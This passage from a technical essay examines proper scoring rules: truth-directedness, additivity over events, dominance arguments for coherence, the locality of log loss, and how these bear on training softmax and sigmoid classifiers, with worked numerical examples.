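A truth-directed loss need not be proper. Absolute loss, |q − y|, is truth-directed by definition because it is the distance from the truth, but it is improper because it rewards exaggeration. Truth-directedness requires only that increasing the report lowers the loss if the event is true and raises it if the event is false. Propriety also restricts the relative rates of these changes. For a smooth proper loss, a small increase in a report of 0.8 must lower the loss if the event is true by a quarter as much as it raises the loss if the event is false, because the odds are 4 to 1. Under absolute loss, the two changes are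 the same size at every report, which is right only at 0.5.

Joyce describes a repair that he credits to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Any smooth loss for true events that falls steadily as the report q rises can be matched with a loss for false events that makes the pair strictly proper. If the loss for a true event stays at 1 − q, as in absolute loss, the matching loss for a false event is −q − ln(1 − q), apart from a constant. A report of 0.6 then loses 0.4 if the event is true and 0.316 if it is false. A report of 0.9 loses 1.403 if the event is false, so exaggerating no longer reduces the expected loss.

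### Three outcomes: strict propriety is not enough

With three outcomes, a strictly proper loss can penalize a move toward the truth. The example below is a calculation made here rather than a published one. Let d₂ and d₃ be the errors on outcomes 2 and 3, meaning the reported probability minus the truth value, and let the loss be

d₂² − d₂d₃ + d₃²

This loss is strictly proper among coherent forecasts. To check, let e₂ and e₃ be the gaps between the report and the forecaster's own probabilities. As with squared loss, the terms that mix these gaps with the randomness of the outcome average to zero, and the excess expected loss is

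e₂² − e₂e₃ + e₃² = (e₂ − e₃/2)² + ¾e₃²

It is zero only if both gaps are zero. The report on outcome 1 must then be honest as well, since the probabilities sum to 1.

Now suppose outcome 1 happens. The forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a loss of 0.16 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.13. The forecast (0.6, 0.4, 0) has a higher loss, 0.16, even though it is truer. It gives more probability to the actual outcome, less to outcome 3, and the same to outcome 2.

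The loss above is less artificial than it looks. Suppose outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are a draw, a home win and an away win, coded as 0, 1 and −1. The forecaster's estimate of the code is then the probability of a home win minus the probability of an away win, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the home win, the away win and the code. If the match is a draw, moving the last 0.1 of probability from the away win to the draw changes the estimate of the code from 0.3 to 0.4. This increases the squared error on the code by more than it reduces the squared error on the away win, so the loss rises.

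For coherent forecasts, the same loss can also take the form

(3/2)d₂² + (3/2)d₃² − (1/2)d₁²

where d₁ is the error on outcome 1. This version is additive over the outcomes, but its last term rewards error. Additivity therefore doesn't guarantee truth-directedness unless the separate terms are themselves well behaved.

The lemma's proof doesn't carry over because there is now a third case. With a single event, no other case could make up for a higher loss when the event is true. Here, switching from the first forecast to the second changes the loss by +0.03 under outcome 1, −0.07 under outcome 2 and +0.23 under outcome 3. A forecaster whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 expects the switch to lower the loss by 0.01, as propriety requires, but only because the lower loss under outcome 2 outweighs the higher loss under outcome 1.

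Strict propriety still guarantees a lower loss when the actual outcome gains probability and all the others shrink in the same proportion. The new forecast is then a mixture of the old one and certainty in the actual outcome. Its expected loss is higher than the old forecast's under the old probabilities but lower under the new ones. The two sets of probabilities differ only in the extra weight on the actual outcome, so the new forecast's loss must be lower when that outcome happens. In a softmax, raising the actual outcome's raw score and leaving the others alone has this effect. Under the example loss, moving from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.32, 0.08) lowers the loss from 0.13 to about 0.083.

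A sum of strictly proper single-event losses falls whenever some probabilities move toward their events' truth values and the others stay fixed. By Schervish's lemma, the loss falls for each event whose probability moves, and it is unchanged for the rest. For example, if only the first of three events occurs, moving from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4, 0) lowers the Brier loss from 0.42 to 0.32.

How much a failure of truth-directedness matters depends on the purpose. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* regards truth-directedness as a more plausible requirement than propriety for a measure of accuracy, but notes that the comparison changes when the aim is to elicit someone's probabilities. Training is more like elicitation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a softmax trained on the example loss would still reach the true frequencies. But the loss would be a poor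 way to judge individual forecasts after the match, because it could favor one that was further from the truth.

### From propriety to strict propriety

Campbell-Moore and Levinstein derive strict propriety from truth-directedness, propriety, and additivity over events. They call truth-directedness "non-negotiable" and regard additivity as common and plausible. Their theorem applies to losses that allow any report between 0 and 1 for each event, whether or not the reports are coherent.

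This freedom is what reduces the theorem to a single event. Since the total loss is a sum, its expected value is the sum of the expected losses for the separate events. If the loss for one event were improper, a forecaster could change the report on that event alone and lower the total, which would make the total improper too. Changing one report at a time also shows that each event's loss is truth-directed. (Coherent forecasters always give 1 to an event that is certain to happen and 0 to one that is certain not to. For these events, truth-directedness alone makes the honest report uniquely best.)

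For each event, the expected loss of a dishonest report q exceeds that of the honest report p by the integral of |p − t|w(t) over the thresholds t between them. Truth-directedness requires the loss to fall as the report rises if the event is true, so the loss cannot be flat between p and q, and some of those thresholds must have positive weight. Since |p − t| is positive everywhere except at p, the integral is positive. Each event's loss is therefore strictly proper, and any dishonest report on any event raises the expected total.

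The theorem excludes losses such as squared loss with some of its weight removed. If thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 have no weight, every report in that range has a loss of 0.09 when the event is true and 0.36 when it is false. The loss is still proper, but a forecaster whose probability is 0.6 can report 0.7 without increasing the loss. If this loss scores both rain and no rain, the incoherent forecast (0.7, 0.4) has the same total as (0.6, 0.4), whether or not it rains. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane call such losses *merely proper* and give general conditions under which an incoherent set of forecasts has the same score as a coherent one.

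### Pruss's counterexample without additivity

Pruss (2022), in *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety*, shows that the other two premises are not enough. Suppose a forecaster reports a for rain and b for no rain, and the two numbers need not sum to 1. Pruss's loss replaces this pair with the nearest coherent pair and then takes the Brier loss. The nearest coherent probability of rain is

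(1 + a − b)/2

For the report (0.7, 0.5) this is 0.6, so the report has the same loss as (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't. The reports (0.3, 0.1) and (1, 0.8) also have these losses.

This loss is proper because every report receives the Brier loss of some coherent forecast, and no coherent forecast has a lower expected loss than the honest one. It is also truth-directed. If it rains, raising a or lowering b raises the corrected probability of rain and so lowers the loss, and the reverse holds if it stays dry. But it isn't strictly proper among all reports, since a forecaster who believes (0.6, 0.4) expects the same loss from reporting (0.7, 0.5).

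The loss when it rains is (1 − a + b)²/2. Expanding it gives a term in ab, which no sum of separate losses for a and b can contain. Ordinary Brier loss is larger by exactly (a + b − 1)²/2, so Pruss has in effect removed the penalty for reports that don't sum to 1. The ab term is also why the proof above fails. A forecaster who believes rain has probability 0.6, but has already reported 0.5 for no rain, minimizes expected loss by reporting 0.7 for rain. Truth-directedness allows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.5) to tie, because moving from one to the other brings one number closer to the truth and takes the other further away.

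The missing strictness matters for arguments that probabilities ought to be coherent, which rely on the theorem that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent one has a lower loss whatever happens. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, Pruss (2021) proves that the theorem holds without additivity if a loss is continuous on coherent forecasts and strictly proper among all reports. The theorem fails for the 2022 example, because no coherent forecast has a lower loss than (0.6, 0.4) in both kinds of weather, so none has a lower loss than (0.7, 0.5) either. Pruss doesn't find additivity very plausible, and concludes that the theorem adds little to the case for strict propriety.

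For coherent forecasts, Pruss's loss is the ordinary Brier loss, which is strictly proper, so the counterexample doesn't affect a softmax, whose outputs always sum to 1. It does matter for a network with separate sigmoid outputs for rain and no rain. If it rains on 60% of days that look alike to the network, outputs of 0.7 and 0.5 minimize the average loss, and so do outputs of 0.3 and 0.1. Minimizing the loss determines only the difference between the outputs, so it doesn't push their sum toward 1. Rescaling a network's outputs to sum to 1 before scoring them gives a similar loss, which scores 0.75 and 0.5 as 0.6 and 0.4. In both cases, the corrected values of 0.6 and 0.4 should be used as the probabilities.

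A softmax has a different problem. Its outputs always sum to 1, so they can't change one at a time, and the first step of Campbell-Moore and Levinstein's proof is not available. A second calculation made here shows that the conclusion can then fail. Suppose a model gives probabilities to a north, south, east or west wind. Draw each direction as an arrow of length 1 from a common point, and average the arrows according to their probabilities. Let the loss be the squared distance between the tip of this average arrow and the tip of the arrow for the actual wind. If the wind is from the north, and the probabilities of south, east and west are s, e and w, the loss is

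(2s + e + w)² + (e − w)² = 4s² + 4s(e + w) + 2e² + 2w²

Suppose a forecast assigns probabilities to north, east, south and west winds, and its loss is the squared distance between the true direction and the probability-weighted average of the four directions, each treated as a unit vector. This loss is truth-directed because it falls whenever probability moves from a false direction to the true one. It is also proper, because reporting one's actual probabilities gives the average with the lowest expected squared distance. For coherent forecasts it is additive over events, since it equals twice the Brier loss minus twice the squared error on the event "north or south". But it is not strictly proper, because a forecast of 0.25 for each direction has a loss of 1 whichever way the wind blows, and so does a forecast of 0.5 for north and 0.5 for south. For a softmax model, strict propriety therefore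 needs a direct check, such as whether the convex function that generates the loss is linear along any segment.

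## Whether losses should be summed over events

A loss that is additive over events scores each event separately and adds up the results. In symbols,

L(q, i) = Σ_A s_A(q(A), y_A)

where A runs over a list of events, q(A) is the probability reported for A, and y_A is 1 if A is true when outcome i happens and 0 otherwise. Each s_A is a loss for a single event. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein needed additivity to get from propriety to strict propriety, and much of the philosophical literature assumes it.

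With two outcomes and coherent forecasts, every loss is additive. The probability of rain determines the probability of no rain, so any loss depends on one probability and one truth value. Additivity restricts the choice of loss only when there are three or more outcomes or when forecasters may report incoherent forecasts.

### Which events go into the sum

Authors differ on which events to sum over. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) allows any finite list of events and applies the same single-event loss to each. *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity* (Pettigrew, 2021) sums over every set of outcomes and lets the loss function differ from set to set. In machine learning, the sum usually covers only the individual outcomes.

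For Brier loss and coherent forecasts, it makes no difference whether the sum covers the outcomes or every set of them. Let dᵢ be the error on outcome i, meaning the reported probability minus the truth value. These errors sum to 0, because the probabilities and the truth values both sum to 1. The error on a set is the sum of its members' errors. Squaring this for each of the 2ⁿ sets and adding up gives

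2^(n−1) Σᵢ dᵢ² + 2^(n−2) Σ_{i≠j} dᵢdⱼ

because outcome i belongs to 2^(n−1) sets, and outcomes i and j belong together to 2^(n−2). Since the square of Σᵢ dᵢ is 0, the sum of the products dᵢdⱼ is −Σᵢ dᵢ², and the total comes to

2^(n−2) Σᵢ dᵢ²

Lewis and Fallis point out in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* that the factor is 2 for three outcomes. It raises the football forecast's loss after a home win from 0.38 to 0.76. Twenty outcomes form more than a million sets, but there is no need to score each one, because the total is always 262,144 times the sum over the twenty outcomes. Since the factor is constant, it doesn't affect how forecasts compare.

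Log loss is different. Suppose the first of four runners wins a race. One forecast gave the runners probabilities of winning of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and another gave them 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0.

| Loss | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, outcomes only | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Brier, every set | 4.32 | 5.12 |
| Summed binary log, outcomes only | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Summed binary log, every set | 12.24 | 12.88 |

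The second forecast has the lower binary log loss when the loss is summed over the outcomes, but the first has the lower loss when it is summed over every set of outcomes. The pairs of runners cause this reversal, because the first forecast gave 0.4 to each of the three pairs that include the winner, while the second gave only 0.2 to two of them. Both sums are strictly proper, so we can't use propriety to choose between them.

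### Where categorical log loss fits

The usual formula for categorical log loss, −Σᵢ yᵢ ln qᵢ, adds −ln q for the true outcome and 0 for each false one. Taken literally, Pettigrew's definition makes this loss additive, although Pettigrew lists it as non-additive. The definition allows a different function for each event, so the function can be zero for every event that contains more than one outcome. Log loss is non-additive only under a stricter definition, such as Lewis and Fallis's, which uses the same function for all events. Applying −ln q to every true event gives a different loss, which for the football forecast is 1.273 instead of 0.693.

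Whether log loss is called additive matters less than whether each of its terms is proper by itself. The term for an event is −ln q if the event happens and 0 otherwise, where q is the reported probability. A forecaster who gives the event probability p expects a loss of −p ln q from this term, so the best report is q = 1 whatever p is, and the term is improper. If incoherent reports are allowed, a continuous additive loss is strictly proper exactly when each of its terms is strictly proper. The theorems about additive, strictly proper losses therefore don't apply to log loss, whether it is classed as additive with improper terms or as not additive.

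Pettigrew's *enhanced log* rule repairs the term by adding the reported probability to it. A true event costs −ln q + q, and a false event costs q. The expected loss is

−p ln q + q

Its slope is 1 − p/q, which is zero only at q = p, so the term is strictly proper. The added q acts as a price on probability, which stops a forecaster from raising every report to 1. For a coherent forecast summed over the outcomes, the total price is always 1, so the loss is

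−ln qₖ + Σᵢ qᵢ = −ln qₖ + 1

This equals the categorical log loss plus one, so ordinary cross-entropy for a softmax is a sum of strictly proper single-event losses minus a constant.

The enhanced rule's penalty matters for outputs that need not sum to 1, such as the sigmoid outputs of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67 for the football match. Whichever result occurs, categorical log loss is lower for these outputs than for the coherent forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the enhanced rule gives the coherent forecast the lower loss. Under the enhanced rule, the losses for a home win, a draw and an away win are 2.43, 2.54 and 2.65 for the sigmoid outputs, and 1.69, 2.20 and 2.61 for the coherent forecast.

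The enhanced rule is also less symmetric than binary log loss. The loss for giving probability 1 to a false event is 1 instead of infinite, while the loss for giving probability 0 to a true event is still infinite.

The choice of events matters here too. Pettigrew sums the enhanced rule over every set, which for coherent forecasts gives half the summed binary log loss over every set, plus 2^(n−1), rather than categorical log loss plus a constant. In the race, the forecast that gave the winner 0.2 scores better under the enhanced rule if the sum covers the outcomes, but the one that gave the winner 0.1 scores better if it covers every set.

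### A strictly proper loss that is not a sum

Pettigrew also gives a strictly proper loss that no sum over events can reproduce, the *logsumexp* rule. It comes from the general recipe for proper losses, using the convex function

G(q) = ln(1 + Σ_A exp(q(A)))

The loss is

−G(q) − Σ_A (y_A − q(A)) exp(q(A)) / (1 + Σ_B exp(q(B)))

(Pettigrew's printed formula has a plus sign before the second term, but strict propriety requires a minus.) The denominator contains every report, so the effect of changing one report depends on the others. For example, suppose the only events on the list are rain and no rain, and it rains. If the report for no rain is 0.4, raising the report for rain from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.027. If the report for no rain is 0, the same change lowers the loss by 0.015. Under an additive loss, the two reductions would be equal.

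### The dominance theorem

One forecast *dominates* another if its loss is lower whatever happens. Predd and colleagues proved that, under a sum of continuous, strictly proper single-event losses, every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent one.

*Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew, 2018) uses the example of someone who gives an event probability 0.9 and its negation 0.2. If the event is rain, the total Brier loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 on a wet day and 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45 on a dry one. The probabilities sum to 1.1, and subtracting 0.05 from each gives the coherent forecast (0.85, 0.15). Its losses are 0.045 on a wet day and 1.445 on a dry one, 0.005 lower in each case.

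The gain is the same both times, which can be seen by plotting each pair of reports as a point in a square. The coherent forecasts lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the truth values on a wet day and a dry day. Brier loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the end that matches the outcome. The point (0.85, 0.15) is the foot of the perpendicular from (0.9, 0.2) to the diagonal, so by Pythagoras' theorem its squared distance to each end is smaller by the squared length of the perpendicular, 0.005.

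A coherent forecast dominates this incoherent pair only if its probability of rain is between about 0.842 and 0.851. A forecast of 0.5 for each event is coherent, but it loses 0.5 on a wet day, ten times as much as the incoherent pair.

The general proof by Predd and colleagues follows the same steps:

1. For each possible case, write down the truth values of all the listed events as a point. As the statistician Bruno de Finetti showed, the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these points.
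2. An additive, strictly proper loss equals a Bregman divergence d(v, f) from the truth values v to the forecast f, plus the loss of a perfect forecast in that case.
3. Let g be the coherent forecast with the smallest d(g, f). Bregman divergences obey a version of Pythagoras' theorem, d(v, g) ≤ d(v, f) − d(g, f), for every possible v.

So g's loss is lower than f's by at least d(g, f) in every case, though infinite losses need extra care. No forecast dominates a coherent one. If one did, it would have a lower expected loss under the coherent forecast's own probabilities, which strict propriety rules out.

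Predd and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two events, one of which implies the other. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "dog" and 0.55 for "animal". These probabilities are incoherent because every dog is an animal. The nearest coherent forecast under Brier loss is 0.75 for both.

| Photograph shows | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.205 | 0.125 |
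| Another animal | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| No animal | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The loss falls by 0.08 in two of the cases and by 0.48 in the other.

### The theorem without additivity

Pettigrew set out to show that continuity and strict propriety are enough for dominance. He replaces the Bregman divergence with the excess expected loss, which is the extra loss that a coherent forecaster expects from adopting the incoherent forecast. He then looks for the coherent forecaster who expects the smallest excess, and argues that this forecaster's probabilities dominate the incoherent forecast.

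The theorem is true, but Pettigrew's proof of it was wrong. In *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Nielsen found mistakes in the argument that a smallest excess exists and in how the proof uses it. Pettigrew assumed that the excess varies continuously with the forecaster's probabilities and is strictly convex. Both assumptions can fail when losses are infinite. Under the enhanced log rule, for example, a forecast that gives rain probability 0 has an infinite loss if it rains. The excess someone expects from that forecast is zero if they give rain no chance, but infinite if they give it even a one-in-a-million chance.

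Even strict convexity would not have guaranteed a minimum. The function that equals (x − 1)² for 0 ≤ x < 1 and equals 1 at x = 1 is strictly convex, but it gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. The last mistake was to conclude that the new forecast always has a lower loss than the old one, which doesn't follow if both losses are infinite.

Nielsen repairs the proof by showing that the excess is lower semicontinuous, which is weaker than continuity but still guarantees that the excess reaches a minimum. To handle infinite losses, Nielsen mixes the resulting forecast with a small amount of another forecast that gives every outcome some probability. The original proof is easy to fix for losses that are always finite, such as Brier loss. Nielsen's version also needs continuity only among coherent forecasts.

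Pruss found a different proof at about the same time. It represents each forecast as a point whose coordinates are its losses under the n outcomes. If no weighted average of the coherent forecasts' points were lower than the incoherent forecast's point in every coordinate, a flat surface would separate the incoherent forecast's point from those averages. The surface's slope would give probabilities under which the incoherent forecast has an expected loss no higher than that of any coherent one. Strict propriety rules that out, so some weighted average must be lower in every coordinate. The rest of the proof, which needs a condition such as continuity, shows that an actual coherent forecast does at least as well as this average.

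Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, finds the weakest condition that can replace continuity and gives a strictly proper rule for two outcomes that fails it. The rule amounts to the spherical score, plus one point if the outcome the forecast rated more likely happens, with ties going to the first outcome. The negative of this score is a loss. A coherent forecast can earn the extra point under only one of the two outcomes, and its loss under the other is at least −0.707. Suppose an incoherent report has a loss of −1.2 under both outcomes. No coherent forecast beats it under both, although every coherent forecaster expects a lower loss from reporting honestly. Adding a bonus for correct classification to a proper loss can therefore remove the guarantee that, for every incoherent report, some coherent forecast has a lower loss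 whatever happens.

Pruss also questions what the theorem can prove to someone who thinks that certain incoherent probabilities are reasonable. Propriety guarantees only that coherent forecasters never expect a lower loss from a different forecast. Someone who accepts some incoherent forecasts, and can calculate expected values from them, would want the same guarantee for those forecasts. No loss can provide it if every incoherent forecast is dominated by a coherent one, because a sensible way of calculating expected values must favor an option that is better whatever happens. Such a person can therefore reasonably reject one of the theorem's premises. The objection has little bearing on training, where the target is a set of frequencies, which are always coherent.

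### Reasons to sum, and reasons not to

The theorem holds without additivity, so the case for summing needs other grounds. Pettigrew finds additivity natural when a loss is an amount of something, such as money, whose value to its owner rises in proportion to the amount. If errors on three events cost £2, £3 and £5, the total cost is £10. This fits the stallholder's problem, where each decision depends on the probability of one event.

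Other decisions depend on several probabilities at once. Someone betting on the most likely of three results needs to know which probability is highest. The bettor's loss can jump where the two highest probabilities cross, whatever their value. A sum of losses over events can jump only where a single event's probability passes a fixed value, so it cannot represent the bettor's loss.

Pettigrew's 2016 book, *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, defended additivity by arguing that a person's degrees of belief are only a collection of separate beliefs. Representing them all with a single mathematical function does not unify them, because a function is itself only a collection of assignments. The argument fits a network with separate sigmoids better than one with a softmax, in which raising one raw score lowers every other probability.

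Another reason to sum losses is convenience. If every term is strictly proper, so is the total, and we can leave out a term without affecting the others. For example, if an annotator has marked whether a photograph shows a dog but not whether it shows a car, we can drop the "car" term. Pruss regards additivity as mainly a simplifying assumption.

The main objection is that a sum may miss features of the forecast as a whole. Suppose two events are both true. One might think it more accurate to give them the same probability than different ones, since a perfect forecast would treat them alike. Pettigrew replies that Brier loss already favors equal probabilities here. Reports of 0.9 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.26, while reports of 0.7 for both have a total of 0.18. The total is lower for equal reports because (1 − q)² is a convex function of q, but not every strictly proper loss is convex.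 One of the losses in Pettigrew's 2018 paper is 1 − 3q² + 2q³ for a true event and 2q³ for a false one. Under this loss, if both events are true, reports of 0.1 and 0.5 have a total of 1.472, while reports of 0.3 for both have a higher total of 1.568.

Coherence is also a feature of the whole forecast, and the dominance theorem shows that additive losses favor it without any special term. In the 2016 book, Pettigrew reasoned that because beliefs lack unity, additive losses could presumably capture any feature that matters. By 2021 Pettigrew considered this presumption a "flimsy basis" for an argument, because nobody had surveyed the possible features and additive losses had been shown to capture only two, equal probabilities and coherence. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen had complained that assuming additivity excludes plausible measures "more or less by fiat". Pruss suggests that getting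 everything right has an extra value, which a sum would miss.

Pruss gives a more detailed example. Alice gives probability 0.9 to Bob being 77 and 0.1 to Bob being 78. Intuitively, this is a better forecast if Bob is 76 than if Bob is 26, but her Brier loss summed over single ages is 1.82 in both cases. Summed instead over the events "Bob is at most 0 years old", "Bob is at most 1 year old" and so on, her Brier loss is 1.01 if Bob is 76 and 51.01 if Bob is 26.

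This remedy depends on coherence. Pruss imagines that Alice and a second forecaster, Darin, both give 0.9 to every event covering between 2 and 140 of the 141 possible ages. On single ages, Alice gives 0.9 to 77 and 0.1 to 78, Darin gives 0.9 to 27 and 0.1 to 28, and both give 0 to all the others. The two forecasts differ only on the single ages 27, 28, 77 and 78, and none of these is correct if Bob is 76 or 26. So under any additive loss, the difference between Alice's loss and Darin's is the same in both cases, even though Alice seems closer to the truth if Bob is 76 and Darin seems closer if he is 26.

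The example shows that additive losses can't capture every judgment about incoherent forecasts. It is a weaker objection to using additive losses on coherent forecasts. One could also argue that being close to the right age is a separate virtue rather than part of accuracy. Lewis and Fallis draw that distinction in a different debate.

Pruss reports that when there are infinitely many outcomes and a forecast covers every set of them, no additive loss can be proper and also make every incoherent report worse in expectation. Pruss expects defenders of accuracy arguments to respond by looking for other losses, and infers that they are not deeply committed to additivity. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, notes a related limit on the dominance arguments, which is that the best of them cover only finitely many propositions. Neither problem arises for a classifier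 with a fixed list of labels.

Additivity also doesn't determine how much weight each event should get, which is a more practical problem. Lewis and Fallis describe a Brier loss with a weight of 1 on the proposition that squirrels eat nuts and one millionth on every other proposition. It is additive and strictly proper, but nobody would accept it as a measure of how accurate a person's beliefs are. (They also object that the usual additive losses violate Elimination.) An unweighted sum has the same problem, because the choice of events acts as a weighting. If a network has a hundred labels for breeds of dog and one for cars, most of the terms in its loss concern dogs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would not change the optimum, but a model with limited capacity may give up accuracy on cars to improve on breeds.

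### Softmax and sigmoid outputs

A softmax always gives a coherent forecast, so the dominance theorem offers no way to improve it. A softmax also doesn't need an additive loss, because strict propriety among coherent forecasts is enough to make the true frequencies optimal.

For separate sigmoids, each term of the loss should be strictly proper by itself, as in Brier loss, binary log loss and the enhanced log rule. If every combination of labels is possible, any set of outputs is coherent, so the theorem again does not apply. When the outputs are incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower loss on that example whatever the true label is, so the outputs can be corrected without knowing the label.

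The right correction depends on the loss. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. The values below give, for each loss, the nearest coherent forecast and the range of coherent forecasts with a lower total loss than the original whether or not it rains. The cubic loss is 2q³ when an event given probability q is false.

| Loss | Nearest probability of rain | Range that dominates |
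|---|---|---|
| Enhanced log | 0.818 | 0.814 to 0.819 |
| Brier | 0.850 | 0.842 to 0.851 |
| Summed binary log | 0.857 | 0.849 to 0.859 |
| Cubic | 0.885 | 0.879 to 0.886 |

No probability of rain is in all four ranges. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman raised this problem as an objection to dominance arguments. If several losses are acceptable, a person with incoherent beliefs may have no alternative that is better under all of them. Pettigrew tentatively answers by requiring the divergence behind the loss to be symmetric, which leaves only Brier loss. The objection is less serious for someone training a network, who has already chosen a loss, but the correction has to match that loss.

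For the enhanced log rule, the correction is to divide the outputs by their sum, which gives 0.818 here. Doing this under Brier loss can increase the loss, which on a wet day rises from 0.05 to 0.066. For Brier loss, the correction is to subtract the same amount from each output, as long as none becomes negative. For summed binary log loss, it is to subtract the same amount from each raw score until the sigmoids sum to 1. In the football example, subtracting 1.85 from the raw scores changes the outputs from 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67 to 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, which lowers the summed binary log loss by about 1.19 whatever the result of the match.

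## How probability on wrong outcomes should count

Suppose the home side wins, and compare the football forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with a forecast of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both gave the home win a probability of 0.5, but they divided the rest differently between the draw and the away win. The common losses disagree about whether this matters. (The spherical loss here is 1 minus the spherical score.)

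| Loss | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical log | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Brier | 0.380 | 0.500 |
| Summed binary log | 1.273 | 1.386 |
| Spherical | 0.189 | 0.293 |

Brier loss prefers the more even forecast because, for coherent forecasts, it equals

1 − 2qₖ + Σⱼ qⱼ²

where k is the actual outcome. The sum of squares grows as the probability becomes more concentrated. The spherical score, qₖ/√(Σⱼ qⱼ²), uses the same two quantities but divides one by the root of the other. When two forecasts give the actual outcome the same positive probability, Brier and spherical losses therefore always rank them the same way. Summed binary log loss has its own reason for preferring an even spread. The cost of a false outcome, −ln(1 − q), rises faster and faster with q, so a single probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, while 0.3 and 0.2 together cost 0.580.

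### Why log loss is the only local one

With three or more outcomes, categorical log loss is essentially the only strictly proper loss that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability the model gave to the outcome that happened.

To see why, suppose that a loss has the form L(q, i) = fᵢ(qᵢ), with each fᵢ smooth, and that the forecaster gives every outcome some probability. Starting from the honest report, moving a tiny amount of probability ε from outcome 2 to outcome 1 changes the expected loss by about

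ε[p₁f₁′(p₁) − p₂f₂′(p₂)]

If this were not zero, a move in one direction or the other would lower the expected loss. Propriety therefore requires

p₁f₁′(p₁) = p₂f₂′(p₂)

Now hold p₁ at 0.2 and let p₂ vary between 0 and 0.8, with p₃ making up the difference. The left side doesn't change, so p₂f₂′(p₂) must be the same for every p₂ in that range. Repeating the argument with smaller values of p₁ extends the range up to 1, and other pairs of outcomes give the same constant. If we call it −c, then fᵢ′(p) = −c/p, and

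fᵢ(p) = −c ln p + a constant

Only the loss's unit of measurement and a constant added for each outcome, independent of the forecast, can still vary. The argument fails with two outcomes, because fixing p₁ also fixes p₂ = 1 − p₁. In that case, every loss on coherent forecasts is local.

Parry and colleagues state the theorem for probability densities and credit it to Bernardo and Dawid. They also study a weaker kind of locality, in which the loss may depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the observed value x. This allows other proper losses. For a bell-curve forecast with mean m and variance v, for example, one of them is

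(x − m)²/(2v²) − 1/v

These losses don't require the density to integrate to 1, which helps when its integral is hard to calculate. But they only work for outcomes that have neighbors, such as temperatures, because they use the density's slope, which isn't defined for a plain list of labels.

The theorem doesn't settle whether locality is desirable. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, argues that it is not. Suppose two forecasts give the actual outcome no probability, but one is certain of a single wrong outcome and the other is split evenly between two. Dunn regards the even split as more accurate because it gives no single falsehood more than half the probability. Log loss is infinite for both. Other philosophers hold that only the total probabilities on truth and falsehood should count, and on that view log loss is right to score the two forecasts equally.

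### Ruling out a suspect

Lewis and Fallis accept for the sake of argument that an even spread over wrong outcomes is better, but argue that Brier loss gives it too much weight. Suppose that Tom committed a murder, and that a detective gives the three suspects, Tom, Dick and Harry, probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. New evidence then clears Harry and has no bearing on the choice between Tom and Dick, so the probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The detective seems to have made progress, but the Brier loss has risen from 1.10 to 1.13.

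The principle behind the example is *Elimination*. Setting a false outcome's probability to zero while keeping the other probabilities in the same ratios must lower a forecast's loss. Summed binary log loss satisfies this principle in the detective's case but violates it in a more extreme one.

| Loss | From (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) | From (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) |
|---|---|---|
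| Brier | 1.10 to 1.13 | 1.28 to 1.47 |
| Summed binary log | 3.07 to 2.77 | 3.80 to 3.89 |
| Categorical log | 1.95 to 1.39 | 2.56 to 1.95 |
| Spherical | 0.771 to 0.684 | 0.883 to 0.836 |

Categorical log loss always passes because the actual outcome's probability goes up. The spherical loss also always passes. Rescaling a report doesn't affect its spherical score, so only removing the false outcome matters. Removing it shortens the vector whose length the score divides by, so the score improves.

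With more suspects, the Brier loss can rise for most of an investigation even as the murderer becomes more probable. Suppose there are ten innocent suspects, each three times as probable as the murderer, and the detective clears them one at a time. By the time one innocent suspect is left, the probability of the murderer has risen from 1/31 to 1/4, but the Brier loss has also risen, from 1.03 to 1.13. The loss drops to 0 only when the detective clears the last innocent suspect.

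Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that such cases are common in the history of science. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment counted against the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, the supposed medium of light. It did not distinguish between the theory that the Earth drags the ether along and the truth, that there is no ether. In the paper's example, a physicist of the time gives the no-ether hypothesis a probability of 0.04 and each of the two ether theories 0.48. After the experiment, the probabilities are about 0.08 for no ether, 0.92 for a dragged ether and 0 for a stationary ether, and the Brier loss rises from 1.38 to 1.69.

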